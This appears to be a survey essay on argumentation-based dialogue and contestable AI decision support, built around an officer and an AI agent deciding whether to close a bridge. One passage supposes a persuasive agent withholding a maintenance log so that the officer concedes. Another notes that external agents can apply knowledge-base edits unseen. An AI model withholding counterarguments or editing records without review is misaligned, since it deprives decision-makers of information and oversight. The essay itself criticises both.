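Caminada describes his game as essentially a form of persuasion. In 1995, Walton and Krabbe classified dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each wants, and what the dialogue is for. Four of their types matter most at the bridge. A fifth, negotiation, settles conflicts of interest.

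| Type | Starting point | Aim | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties disagree. | To bring the other party round | The agent wants the bridge open and the officer wants it closed. |
| Information-seeking | One party knows something the other needs. | To pass it on | The officer asks when the gauge last had a service. |
| Inquiry | The parties share a question that neither can answer alone. | To find an answer that both can support with evidence | They work out whether the river will flood. |
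| Deliberation | Somebody has to act. | To decide together what to do | They work out what to do about the bridge tonight. |

The joint decision is a deliberation, but it will include shorter dialogues of the other types, because the officer has to ask about the gauge and the two of them have to form a view about the river. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) summarises a framework proposed by Black and Atkinson that nests dialogues in this way. The participants use inquiry to decide what to believe and persuasion to argue about what to do. The participant whose goal is at stake then makes the final choice according to their own preferences.

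McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons developed the first formal framework for deliberation. It has eight stages, which the participants can visit in almost any order and as often as they like:

1. Open: somebody asks what they should do about the bridge tonight.
2. Inform: they share goals, constraints and facts, such as the missed service.
3. Propose: they suggest closing the bridge or keeping it open.
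4. Consider: they comment on the proposals, for example that closing the bridge cuts off ambulances.
5. Revise: they change goals, constraints or proposals, and somebody suggests stationing a crew on the far side.
6. Recommend: one of them recommends an option, and the others accept or reject it.
7. Confirm: everybody confirms the choice.
8. Close: they end the dialogue.

The moves include proposing, asserting, stating a preference, asking for a justification, rejecting and retracting. A public record shows what each participant has committed to. Xydis and colleagues describe another deliberation system, which allows several proposals at once and ends by selecting one, or none if no option is acceptable.

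An agent built to persuade would lack most of this. It starts with a conclusion, so it has no use for the Revise stage. If the officer suggested a crew on the far side, the agent would treat that as an obstacle to its case, even though the new plan might be better than either of the first two. Some research on persuasion covers opponent modelling, in which an agent estimates what its listener believes. This helps the agent pick the argument most likely to persuade the officer, which may not be the one that matters most for the decision.

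The most serious problem is that such an agent can withhold information. Suppose the agent wants the bridge closed, and it has read the maintenance log but the officer has not. She has ranked the ambulance rule below the others, so she knows of nothing that defeats the argument for closing and concedes at once. If she had known about the missed service, she would have raised it and the agent would have lost. The agent has broken no rule of Caminada's game, because raising counterarguments is the opponent's job. The game's guarantees hold only if the opponent can see every argument.

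This criticism is based on the definitions of persuasion and deliberation rather than on experiments, so it doesn't show how often an agent would mislead an officer. But it is relevant to the systems researchers have built. Xydis and colleagues' survey of applications lists eleven publications under persuasion, seven under inquiry and only three under deliberation.

### A protocol for understanding the agent

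*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents DR-Arg, a system in which the agent tries to help a person understand its decision, a more modest aim than persuading her to agree with it. Earlier methods in this line of work usually assumed that the agent already had a model of what the person knew, and gave her one explanation computed from that model. DR-Arg has no such model and lets her ask questions.

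The agent has a knowledge base containing what it knows about the task, and the person has one, possibly empty, containing what she believes the agent knows. Neither can see the other's knowledge base, but both can see a log of everything either has put forward. The person opens by querying a decision she doesn't understand, and they then take turns. In the table, γ stands for any statement.

| Move | Who can make it | Conditions |
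|---|---|---|
| query(γ) | Person | γ is among the premises of an argument the agent has given. She has not queried it before, and it does not follow from her knowledge base. |
| support(γ) | Agent | The person queried γ in the previous move, and the agent has an argument for γ that it has not yet given. |
| refute(γ) | Either | γ is a premise or the claim of an argument the other party has given, and the speaker has a counterargument to it that they have not yet used. |
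| understand | Person | She can neither query nor refute anything. |
| understand | Agent | It can neither support nor refute anything. |

Both parties can build counterarguments from the other's statements as well as from their own knowledge. If several moves are possible, the person refutes before she queries, and the agent supports before it refutes. The dialogue ends when the person makes the "understand" move.

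Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends. The knowledge bases are finite and nobody can repeat a move, so the parties eventually run out of queries and arguments. Until the dialogue ends, each party always has a move available, because "understand" is available exactly when no other move is.

They also prove that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning that the decision follows from the person's knowledge base after she has added the agent's arguments and removed whatever contradicts them. This result is weaker than it sounds because the agent has an argument for its decision, and the decision always follows once she adds enough of what the agent said.

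In their own example, the dialogue counts as a success even though the agent never answers the person's last objection. The agent claims c on the basis of a and b. The person objects, the agent answers with d, she asks why d, and the agent says that d follows from f. She then argues against f, using a statement the agent made earlier. The agent has no reply, so both make the "understand" move. When she updates her knowledge base, she adds f and drops the rule behind her objection.

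This makes sense if the aim is only to know what the agent thinks, because she can learn that it believes f without believing f herself. In a joint decision it would be a mistake, because an objection the agent can't answer is a reason to reconsider the decision. In Caminada's game, the agent would have lost the point.

DR-Arg also uses classical logic, in which rules have no exceptions. The officer could not object just that r1 doesn't apply tonight. Denying "if the reading is high, the river floods" means claiming that the reading is high and the river does not flood, which is more than she knows. To allow her objection, the agent would have to add a premise to r1, "the gauge works", which she could then dispute. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of logic may be too limited for some real problems, and suggest other frameworks for future work.

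### What the tests of DR-Arg measured

Vasileiou and colleagues first tested DR-Arg with two programs in place of a person and an agent. They measured how much more similar the explainee's knowledge base became to the explainer's after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Dialogue produced the larger increase in 62 of the 64 combinations of knowledge base size and level of conflict. With the largest knowledge bases and the most conflict, similarity rose by 67.6 per cent with dialogue and 37.8 per cent with a single explanation. But those dialogues took 556 moves on average, far too many for a person to sit through. Similarity is also a doubtful measure of understanding, since it rises just as much when the explainee copies a mistake.

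They then ran a study in which people read about Roomie, an imaginary household robot that would not connect to the internet, and asked it why. Of the 97 who finished, 49 received a single explanation. The other 48 could choose follow-up questions from a set of four and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the faults and rated three statements about the interaction. Each participant received $2.50 and could earn up to $2 more for correct answers.

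| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| DR-Arg | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| DR-Arg, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| DR-Arg, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but the gap in comprehension is too large to be explained by the benefit of dialogue alone. Each comprehension question had four possible answers, so somebody who guessed every time would average 1.0. The people who received a single explanation averaged only 0.30, which suggests that something was leading them to wrong answers.

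The story itself is a likely cause. In it, the app showed "connected" and a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use. Both statements reappeared among the answers, and both were wrong, because the app was out of date and the light meant a low battery. Participants in the dialogue group could learn this by asking. If the single explanation left out some of this information, the study compared people who had the answers with people who did not. A better control group would have read everything the robot could say in the dialogue, on one page. If the dialogue group still did better, the difference would be due to asking questions.

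The results for people who asked more questions are also hard to interpret, because participants chose how many to ask. Those who asked more may have been more patient or keener to earn the bonus, and might have done well with any explanation.

The satisfaction score has a smaller problem. One of its three statements was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding", and people who agree with that are presumably less satisfied. Vasileiou and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores for this statement. If they didn't reverse them, the results may understate the advantage of dialogue, since people who received only one explanation probably had more left to ask.

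Roomie's account of its faults was correct, and nobody in the study had to decide anything. Even a perfect version of the study would therefore not show whether questioning an agent helps an officer make good decisions, which is what matters most on the bridge. She could understand the agent's reasoning completely and still make a bad decision by following it. The study does give some reason to think that people learn more about why an agent reached its conclusion when they can ask follow-up questions. An officer needs that understanding before she can spot what is wrong with the conclusion.

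### Dialogues in robot teams and among doctors

Azhar and Sklar began their work on dialogue between a person and a robot sharing a task with Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based dialogue system for human-robot collaboration* (2013). For *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making in a human-robot team* (2017), they recruited 60 people to play a game in which a robot searches an arena for items with input from a human partner. The team earned points for finding items and identifying them correctly. Each person played with two robots and supervised one of them, so that Azhar and Sklar could measure the effect of sharing decisions.

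This design avoids two of the weaknesses of the Roomie study. The points depend on what the team does, and everyone works with both robots, so a difference between the robots can't come from one group having more patient people. But the person supervises one robot and shares decisions with the other, so their role changes as well as the conversation. Isolating the effect of the arguments would require a third robot that shares decisions without giving reasons.

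Shaheen and colleagues designed a game for groups of medical experts, who could be people, artificial agents or both. They first worked out what such consultations require, then wrote the rules and built a prototype web application. In their invented example, a 48-year-old woman has fatigue, constipation, weight gain, drowsiness and dry skin. A psychologist suspects depression. A hormone specialist thinks an underactive thyroid is more likely, because of the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. A general practitioner asks each of them to justify their diagnosis. The psychologist comes to agree with the hormone specialist, and the group then discusses which blood tests to order.

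The game separates three questions that people often run together as "why?":

- A request to explain comes from somebody who accepts a statement but doesn't see why it is true.
- A request to justify comes from somebody who doesn't accept it.
- A request to clarify comes from somebody who doesn't understand one of its terms.

At the bridge, the officer might accept that the gauge missed its service and want to know how that happened. She might doubt that one missed service makes a reading worthless. Or she might not know whether "closed" includes ambulances. If the agent answers the wrong question, they can talk for some time before either of them notices.

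In the example, the experts must also agree before closing the discussion. When the other two want to finish, the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to one of the tests he proposed. They ask why he wants the test, the specialist argues that it isn't necessary yet, and the psychologist agrees to close. Requiring agreement protects minority objections, but an officer facing a rising river needs to be able to end the discussion herself, with any unanswered objections on record.

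Shaheen and colleagues classify the game as inquiry because the experts look for evidence for or against a recommendation. Deciding which tests to order looks more like deliberation, which suggests that the types of dialogue overlap in practice. After a small-scale test with users during development, they concluded that the game meets medical experts' needs for collaboration. The test is evidence that the moves suit the way experts talk, but it does not show that experts reach better diagnoses by using the game.

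### How the agent should behave

These protocols imply some rules of conduct for an agent that takes part in a joint decision, although none of them contains every rule.

When the officer asks for a reason, the agent should give one. DR-Arg builds this into the support move, and in the expert game the reason should also fit the kind of question. If the agent has no further reason, it should say so. Its reasons should come from the knowledge base the solver used. Otherwise the officer could refute one without affecting the result.

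The agent should mark which of its premises are assumptions. A query in DR-Arg can target any premise, but the officer doesn't have time to query them all. If the agent tells her that "the chance of a flood is above 5%" is an assumption and that the gauge's reading is a fact, she can query the assumption first.

The agent should disclose the counterarguments it knows, including those that hurt its own case. A game that Caminada designed with Podlaszewski had a similar rule, which required the proponent to list every counterargument to his own position. Caminada later dropped the rule because people rarely do this in natural discussion except by mistake. His reason fits two people arguing as equals, but the agent has read every maintenance log, and the officer can't raise an objection that depends on a log she has never seen.

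Disclosure is difficult to enforce. Xydis and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether the rules of a dialogue should only keep it coherent or should also refer to participants' private beliefs to ensure honesty. An observer can check coherence from the transcript, but not private beliefs. A shared knowledge base makes disclosure easier to enforce because the solver can list every argument against a conclusion, whether or not the agent mentions it, though facts the agent never enters remain hidden.

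The agent should concede when the officer has answered its argument. In DR-Arg, it can acknowledge her point by playing "understand" and still keep its conclusion. In Caminada's dialogue game, an opponent who concedes an argument that defeats a challenge has to retract that challenge, and the agent should follow the same rule.

The agent should also object when the officer's argument fails. Vasileiou and colleagues contrast DR-Arg with older systems in which agents have fixed attitudes. A "confident" agent asserts anything it can construct an argument for, so in state (a) it could assert both that the bridge should close and that it should stay open. A "cautious" agent accepts a claim only if it can't construct a counterargument. The agent should be cautious about the officer's claims, as long as it counts only counterarguments that the solver has not rejected.

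Suppose she says the bridge should close because the gauge reads 4.2 m. The agent should answer that the gauge missed its service, even though she is in charge and closing the bridge may be the right decision. It should add that the missed service doesn't make the bridge safe. She might then reply that a 5% chance of a flood is enough to justify closing. This reply is r5, so the agent's objection no longer applies. If she ranks r5 and its assumption above the ambulance rule, and the agent knows of nothing else that defeats her argument, it should concede and add both entries to the knowledge base.

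## Contesting a conclusion and revising it

A contestation names a premise, rule, strength or missing argument and makes the system recompute. An officer who tells the agent only that she disagrees gives the solver no new input. Suppose the bridge is in state (c) again, and nobody has added a rule for acting under doubt. The gauge reads high but was not serviced on schedule, r3 (the ambulance rule) ranks below the other rules, and the solver accepts keeping the bridge open.

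### Six ways to contest

| Challenge | Example at the bridge | What the solver recomputes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a fact | The log is wrong, and the gauge did have its service. | It drops C1 and C2, and with them both defeats that depended on the missed service. | Closing accepted |
| Suspend an assumption or a defeasible rule | r3 should not count tonight. | It drops B2, but C2 still defeats the argument for closing. | Neither option accepted |
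| Add an exception | A second gauge agrees, so r4 does not apply. | It builds an argument that undercuts C2. | Closing accepted |
| Change a strength | r3 is as strong as the other rules. | It keeps the same arguments and checks again which rebuttals succeed. | Keeping open still accepted |
| Add an argument | A patrol sees water near the deck, which normally means a flood tonight. | It builds a second argument for a flood and, through r2, a second one for closing. | Closing accepted, if the new rule ranks above r3 |
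| Reject the question | The choice should include closing the bridge to cars only. | Nothing, until somebody writes the new option and its rules. | None yet |

The result depends on the gauge, though the officer might begin with r3 because it concerns the decision itself. Raising r3 doesn't change the labels, and suspending it removes the only argument for keeping the bridge open without reviving the argument for closing it.

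Denying a fact means claiming that it is false, but a user can suspend an entry just to see what changes. ABDA-NL, by Bowers and colleagues, shows the effect of a change before the user applies or cancels it. In the baseball case, for example, switching on an assumption about equity changes the label of "the proceeds should be divided equally" from absent (the solver can derive neither it nor its opposite) to undecided.

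The second gauge and the patrol's report both lead to closing the bridge, but for different reasons. The second gauge restores trust in the first one. The patrol's report leaves the first gauge discredited but gives an independent reason to expect a flood, which would still hold if both gauges turned out to be broken.

Rejecting the question takes the most work. In every rule about the decision, `close_bridge` means closing the bridge to ambulances too. If the officer wants to stop cars but let ambulances through, she and the agent need a new statement, a rule that supports it and a declaration that it conflicts with the other two options. They also have to ask whether an ambulance should be on the bridge if the river may flood.

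### The second gauge

Suppose the officer phones a colleague and learns that a second gauge agrees with the first. She adds two entries. The label r5 is free because this knowledge base doesn't contain the rule for acting under doubt.

| Entry | Plain sentence |
|---|---|
| Fact: `second_gauge_agrees` | A second gauge agrees with the first. |
| r5: `second_gauge_agrees ⇒ -r4` | If a second gauge agrees, then normally r4 does not apply. |

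The solver now builds nine arguments, the seven from state (c) plus D1 for the fact and D2 for `-r4`. There are four defeats: D2 defeats C2, C2 defeats A2 and A3, and A3 defeats B2. In the first pass the solver accepts D2, which nothing defeats, and rejects C2. In the second pass it accepts A2 and A3, because their only defeater has been rejected, and rejects B2. It therefore accepts both `flood_tonight` and `close_bridge`.

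The officer's ranking of r3, which made no difference in state (c), matters again. If all the rules were now equally strong, A3 and B2 would defeat each other and the decision would be undecided.

The agent may still think that closing the bridge is a mistake. Repeating that the gauge missed its service wouldn't help, because r5 already addresses that point. Ranking r4 above r5 wouldn't help either, since an undercut succeeds regardless of their relative strength. The agent has two legitimate moves.

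The agent can question the fact, since the colleague may have read the second gauge this morning, before the river rose. Because the officer entered the agreement as a fact, no argument can attack it, so the agent would have to ask her to withdraw it or enter it as an assumption.

The agent can also accept the fact and look for an exception to r5. Agreement between two gauges is good evidence only if they are unlikely to fail in the same way. If the agent finds that both send their readings through one transmitter, it can add that fact and a rule, r6: if the gauges share a transmitter, then normally r5 does not apply. This restores the result of state (c).

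| Step | Added by | Arguments | Defeats | `close_bridge` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (c) | | 7 | 3 | rejected |
| Second gauge agrees, r5 | Officer | 9 | 4 | accepted |
| Shared transmitter, r6 | Agent | 11 | 5 | rejected |

No step deletes anything, so C2 remains in the knowledge base after the officer's move, with the label "rejected". Anyone who reviews the night can see that she knew about the missed service and why she discounted it. ABDA-NL also highlights the conclusions whose labels have changed and counts the changes from the starting version. Its saved conversations keep each question with the state of the scenario when the user asked it. A useful log would also record who made each change, when, and on what evidence.

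### Correcting one case or the general model

The fact about the second gauge belongs to one night, but r5 could apply to every night and every bridge. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call a method locally contestable if a user can correct its result in a single case. They call it globally contestable if a correction made in one case can improve the results in others, according to a measure chosen in advance. Their system, ArgEval, supports both kinds of correction. It works in three steps:

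1. A language model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and lists the options they mention.
2. For each option, the model writes a general QBAF of arguments for and against. Each argument has a base score and a condition that determines which cases it applies to. One argument against brain surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning.
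3. For a particular case, the model extracts only the relevant details from the description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet, and the DF-QuAD formula computes the strength of each option.

Because every case uses the same general graphs, changing an argument's score affects every later case where the argument applies. Earlier systems that combine language models with QBAFs build a new graph for each case, so they can repeat a mistake someone has already corrected.

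Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Four guidelines yielded 179 treatment entries, which they narrowed to nine common options. They invented 360 patients, one for each combination of values for five features: age, a genetic marker, everyday functioning, tumour location and sex. An algorithm labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, using rules that an oncologist had reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels.

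To test contestation, Dejl and colleagues chose a version of ArgEval with middling results and examined its advice for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy, above a suitable chemotherapy drug. For the radiotherapy, the graph contained the right objections, but the supporting arguments outweighed them, so they adjusted the base scores slightly. For surgery, the arguments were sound, but the language model had not recognised that a tumour in the thalamus met their conditions, and describing two of the patient details more clearly fixed this.

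| Method | Share of labels matched | Agreement with the correct ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.8775 | 0.9578 |
| ArgEval before the corrections (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.8009 | 0.9654 |
| ArgEval after the corrections (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.8784 | 0.9775 |
| Best uncorrected ArgEval (Qwen3-30B) | 0.8818 | 0.9771 |

After corrections based on one patient, the scores matched about 251 more labels across the whole set. This gain was large partly because a third of the invented patients have a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarified description could correct the advice on surgery for many of them at once. Real patients vary more. The scoring is also lenient near the middle, because "not recommended" matches any score up to 0.5, and the adjustment for the examined patient moved the radiotherapy score to just below that threshold. The researchers who made the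 corrections also knew the right answers, whereas a doctor would have to judge which part of the graph was wrong.

Before any corrections, ArgEval's sixteen versions matched between 44 and 88 per cent of the labels. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a flaw in a general graph affects every case that uses it. The best version matched about 14 more labels out of 3,240 than the best result for a language model alone, a difference too small to matter when the version is picked as the best of sixteen. It used far less computation, since the model only has to extract details for each patient. The experiment supports the claim that a correction can carry over to other cases, but Dejl and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

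### How far a correction can move a score

With scores, a user can also start from the answer she wants. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, study QBAFs in which every attack and support has a weight between 0 and 1. Their contestability problem takes a conclusion α and a desired strength s, and asks for new weights w′ such that

σ_w′(α) = s

where σ_w′(α) is the strength of α under those weights. In their example, a system gives a film a score of 0.827 and the user thinks it deserves 0.3.

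Not every strength is attainable. In the earlier QBAF for the bridge, closing had a strength of 0.40, with a weight of 1 on all three connections. Its highest possible strength comes from setting every attack to 0 and leaving the support from the flood argument at 1:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

The lowest comes from setting that support to 0 and leaving the attack from the ambulance argument at 1:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2

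Yin and colleagues prove that every strength between the two limits is attainable if the formula is continuous, as DF-QuAD is. To get 0.95, the officer would need to change a base score or add an argument.

They also prove that DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and two other formulas have properties that make corrections predictable when the graph has no loops:

- Edge-neutrality: a connection with weight 0 has no effect.
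- Edge-stability: if all the connections into an argument have weight 0, its strength equals its base score.
- Edge-directionality: a connection can't affect an argument to which no path leads from it.
- Edge-monotonicity: more weight on an attack never strengthens its target, and more weight on a support never weakens it.

The effect is harder to predict when an argument reaches the conclusion by two paths. "The gauge is unreliable" weakens the flood argument, but it could also support closing the bridge as a precaution. More evidence that the gauge is unreliable could then raise or lower the conclusion's score, and Yin and colleagues give no guarantees for such cases.

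Their algorithm measures how much a tiny change in each weight affects the conclusion's strength. In the bridge example, this sensitivity is −0.3 for the attack from the ambulance argument, −0.2 for the attack from the missed service and 0.2 for the support from the flood argument. The algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the strength closer to the target, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. It always succeeded on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, with average times below 1.5 seconds. The targets were known to be attainable, and nobody checked whether a person would find the new weights reasonable.

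The algorithm accepts any weights that produce the desired result, but a user may prefer to know the smallest change that would reverse the result. Yin and colleagues mention the related counterfactual problem, introduced by Yin, Potyka and Toni, of how to change the base scores so that the decision changes. They interpret a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a weight as the argument's relevance. The table shows every change that would by itself raise the score for closing the bridge from 0.40 to 0.50, where it ties with keeping the bridge open.

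| Number to change | From | To | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score of "close the bridge" | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Base score of the ambulance argument | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Base score of the missed service | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the ambulance argument's attack | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weight of the missed service's attack | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest change is also the hardest to justify, because it makes closing the bridge more attractive without giving a reason. The second gauge gives the officer a reason to lower the base score of the missed service, although that takes twice as large a change. Counterfactuals are more useful for showing where new evidence would matter. With labels, r4 is the only rule in state (c) whose suspension would make the solver accept closing, so the officer should spend her time checking the gauge.

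### How revisions go wrong

An officer who has already decided to close the bridge could try the entries in that table until one supports closing it, and an algorithm that starts from the desired score makes this easier. Starting from the desired score is harmless in a film recommender, where the score is supposed to match the user's taste, but the state of the river doesn't depend on the officer's preferences. A preview like ABDA-NL's warns careful users about side effects, but it also helps users who are looking for a change that gives the answer they want. Vasileiou and colleagues propose a protocol in which people give reasons for their changes, and links from every argument to its source, so that a change without evidence would stand out. A tool could also prompt for the reason before showing the new result.

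A correction that is right for one case can also make others worse. If r5 enters the standing rules, it will restore trust in unserviced gauges at every bridge with two of them, including those where both share a transmitter. Dejl and colleagues checked for such damage by scoring all 360 labelled patients again after the corrections, but their figures are net changes, so the advice could have got worse for some patients. An emergency service has no such labels for past nights, but it can still run the new rule on old cases and ask somebody who knows the river to review each one whose result changes. Until that review is done, r5 should apply only to tonight. Similarly, in ABDA-NL, a curator reviews the scenarios that users suggest to the community before the tool lists them for every visitor.

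Some disagreements remain after every correction, because the officer and the hospital can agree on every fact and still rank r2 and r3 differently. Vasileiou and colleagues leave such judgements to people, which keeps the agent from deciding but doesn't help when two people disagree. The solver can at least compute the result under both rankings, which shows whether they need to settle the matter tonight. In state (c) the bridge stays open under either ranking, so they can settle it later. Once r5 is in place, the outcome depends on the ranking, so somebody has to choose one.

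Vasileiou and colleagues leave open who that should be. They want designers to define who starts a dialogue, how the parties resolve disagreements and when it ends. Without such rules, the officer and the agent could keep adding exceptions, and the result would depend on who added the last one. Bowers and colleagues require a user to confirm every change that the tool's own language model proposes. But ABDA-NL now also lets outside AI agents edit scenarios directly, using a personal token whose permissions the user sets and can revoke. At the bridge, the service could let the agent propose entries but not apply them, name the officer as the person who decides, and set a deadline after which any unanswered objection is recorded.

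### What the law asks

European law gives some people a right to contest a decision and others a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The bridge decision falls outside Article 22 because the officer makes it and a gauge reading isn't personal data.

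Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions in one respect, because it also applies to those a person makes based on an AI system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. According to the text in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, it applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Point 2 covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic, so an agent that advises on closing bridges may well be exempt.

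The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application and does not amend Article 86, so the right to an explanation began to apply on that date. But the Omnibus postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore argue that the right to an explanation, though formally in force, has no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

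A structured argument would provide much of what Article 86 requires. The premises and rules behind the accepted conclusion are the main elements of the decision, and a log of who added each entry shows what the AI system contributed. The explanation would still have to be clear to people with no training, and a printout of the 77 arguments in the baseball case would not be clear to them. And if a language model gave the flood argument a base score of 0.8, the graph would show how that score affected the result but not why the model chose it.

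Article 22 requires a person with the authority to change the decision, and a solver cannot fill that role. Recomputing the labels after an objection does not count as human intervention, and an organisation could comply without any formal arguments if a competent person reconsidered the case. Structured arguments would make that review easier, because the reviewer could see which premise the objection targets and whether it affects the result. But both rights belong to the person affected by the decision, and an interface built only for the officer would give a patient across the river no way to object.

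## Using a language model to translate and to propose arguments

A solver accepts only formal statements, but an officer in a hurry will tell the agent something like "don't trust that gauge". A language model can translate her sentence into an entry for the knowledge base, propose arguments that she hasn't thought of, and put the solver's results into words. However, the translation may not match what she meant, the proposed arguments may be false or leave out the one that matters, and the model may describe the results incorrectly.

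There are good reasons to have the solver work out which conclusions follow from the entries, although a language model could also try.

### Why the solver should decide what follows

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 1,440 problems in ASPIC+ and checked their answers with a solver. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 82.4 per cent of the problems completely right, and the next best got 62.9 per cent. The test left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's proprietary models, which may do better.

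In one of the twelve tasks, the model is given a knowledge base and must find the status of several claims under grounded semantics, which is the same calculation that produced the labels for the bridge. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got every label right in only about 35 per cent of these problems, although both scored close to 90 out of 100 for partial correctness. A nearly correct answer is of little use to the officer if the label on `close_bridge` is wrong. Mistakes were more common on claims with long derivations and on undecided claims.

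Even a model that made no mistakes would add little here, because a solver does the calculation in milliseconds and gives the same answer every time. Contestation depends on that consistency. If the officer adds an entry and a label changes, she knows her entry caused the change. If a language model computed the labels, the change might come from random variation in its output.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding it for correct answers. Its success rate rose from 24 to 80 per cent on constructive tasks, such as finding a change that makes a rejected conclusion accepted, but only from 16 to 27 per cent on tasks that involved analysing a knowledge base. This suggests that models can become good at proposing moves while remaining poor at working out the current state of an argument. However, a move can change the conclusion without being true, so an agent with this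 skill could find an exception that keeps the bridge open even if that exception does not hold tonight.

### How ABDA-NL divides the work

The tool by Bowers and colleagues has three layers. The first is a solver that builds and labels the arguments. The second uses templates to turn formal objects into sentences, filling in descriptions from the glossary. The third is optional and uses language models to translate requests and answer questions. Because templates word the rules and explanations, the tool can put results into words without a language model, and a given rule always appears in the same words.

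When a user describes a new fact, assumption or rule in plain English, the tool follows these steps:

1. The model receives the request and the current scenario, with an instruction to reuse existing symbols where it can.
2. It must fill in a fixed form, or schema. The form asks for the operation, the premises and conclusion as symbols, the type of rule, its strength level, and a glossary entry for every new symbol.
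3. A program rejects forms with missing or clashing symbols, references to unknown rules, or impossible combinations. It tells the model what was wrong and asks again. After three failed attempts, it abandons the request and shows the user the problems.
4. A second call to a model reviews the proposal and notes concerns, such as a mismatch with the request or an overlap with an existing rule. These notes can't block the proposal.
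5. The user sees the proposal as a sentence and in formal notation, and can refine it, cancel it or apply it.
6. If the user applies it, the solver recomputes every label.

The program in step 3 checks only the form of a proposal. It accepts a well-formed entry that misstates the user's meaning, so the advisory review or the user has to catch the error. Two runs on the same request can also produce different proposals. For example, one may reuse an existing symbol while the other adds a new one for the same thing. A duplicate symbol can leave a rule with no effect, as the `gauge_not_serviced` example showed.

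For each question asked in the chat panel, a program selects passages from the scenario's documents by matching words, and includes at least one from every document. The model receives these passages and the solver's labels, and must quote its sources word for word. The server then checks every quotation against the passages. If a draft fails, the model gets one more try, and after a second failure the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

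These checks cover quotations and citations, but not the sentences around them. The model is prompted to repeat the labels correctly, but the description includes no check of each answer for misreported labels. Bowers and colleagues reduce this risk by testing models before offering them. A model must pass every test case in every repetition, and every status it reports must match the solver's.

The solver never uses the documents directly. The chat model could quote the maintenance log accurately, but if the knowledge base lacked `missed_service`, the log would not affect the solver's result. The knowledge base can also contain an entry that no quotation supports.

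Outside AI agents with permission to edit scenarios connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link models to software. They can also request a proposal from the tool. The server never applies a proposal itself, but the agent can, so it can add an entry without any person reading it.

Bowers and colleagues report no study of whether people make better decisions with ABDA-NL, or of how often they notice a wrong proposal.

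### "Don't trust that gauge"

Suppose the bridge is in state (b). The officer has ranked the ambulance rule below the others, nobody has entered the missed service, and the solver accepts closing the bridge. She then reads the maintenance log and tells the agent, "don't trust that gauge". She means the reading is unreliable, so r1 does not apply. The correct translation adds the fact `missed_service`, from which r4 derives `-r1`.

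A careless translation replaces the fact `high_reading` with `-high_reading`, meaning that the gauge does not read above the alert level. This is false, as anyone can check by looking at the gauge, which reads 4.2 m. Later, the officer learns that a second gauge agrees with the first, and adds `second_gauge_agrees` and r5, the rule that r4 normally does not apply when the gauges agree.

| Stage | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
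|---|---|---|
| After "don't trust that gauge" | The solver rejects `flood_tonight` and accepts keeping the bridge open. | The solver has no argument for a flood and accepts keeping the bridge open. |
| After the second gauge | The solver accepts `flood_tonight` and closing the bridge. | The solver still has no argument for a flood and accepts keeping the bridge open. |

With the correct translation, r5 defeats the exception and r1 applies again. The mistranslation never stopped r1 from applying, but it removed the rule's premise, and agreement between the gauges doesn't restore it, so the bridge stays open even though two gauges indicate a flood. The record also lists "a second gauge agrees with the first" next to a claim that the first reading isn't high, so a later reader might take the entry as evidence that the river is low.

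At first, both translations give the decision the officer expected, so checking the decision would not reveal the mistake. She has to read the proposed sentence or test another fact whose effect she can predict. For example, she could suppose that a second gauge agrees. If she expects this to close the bridge but the solver keeps it open, an entry is wrong.

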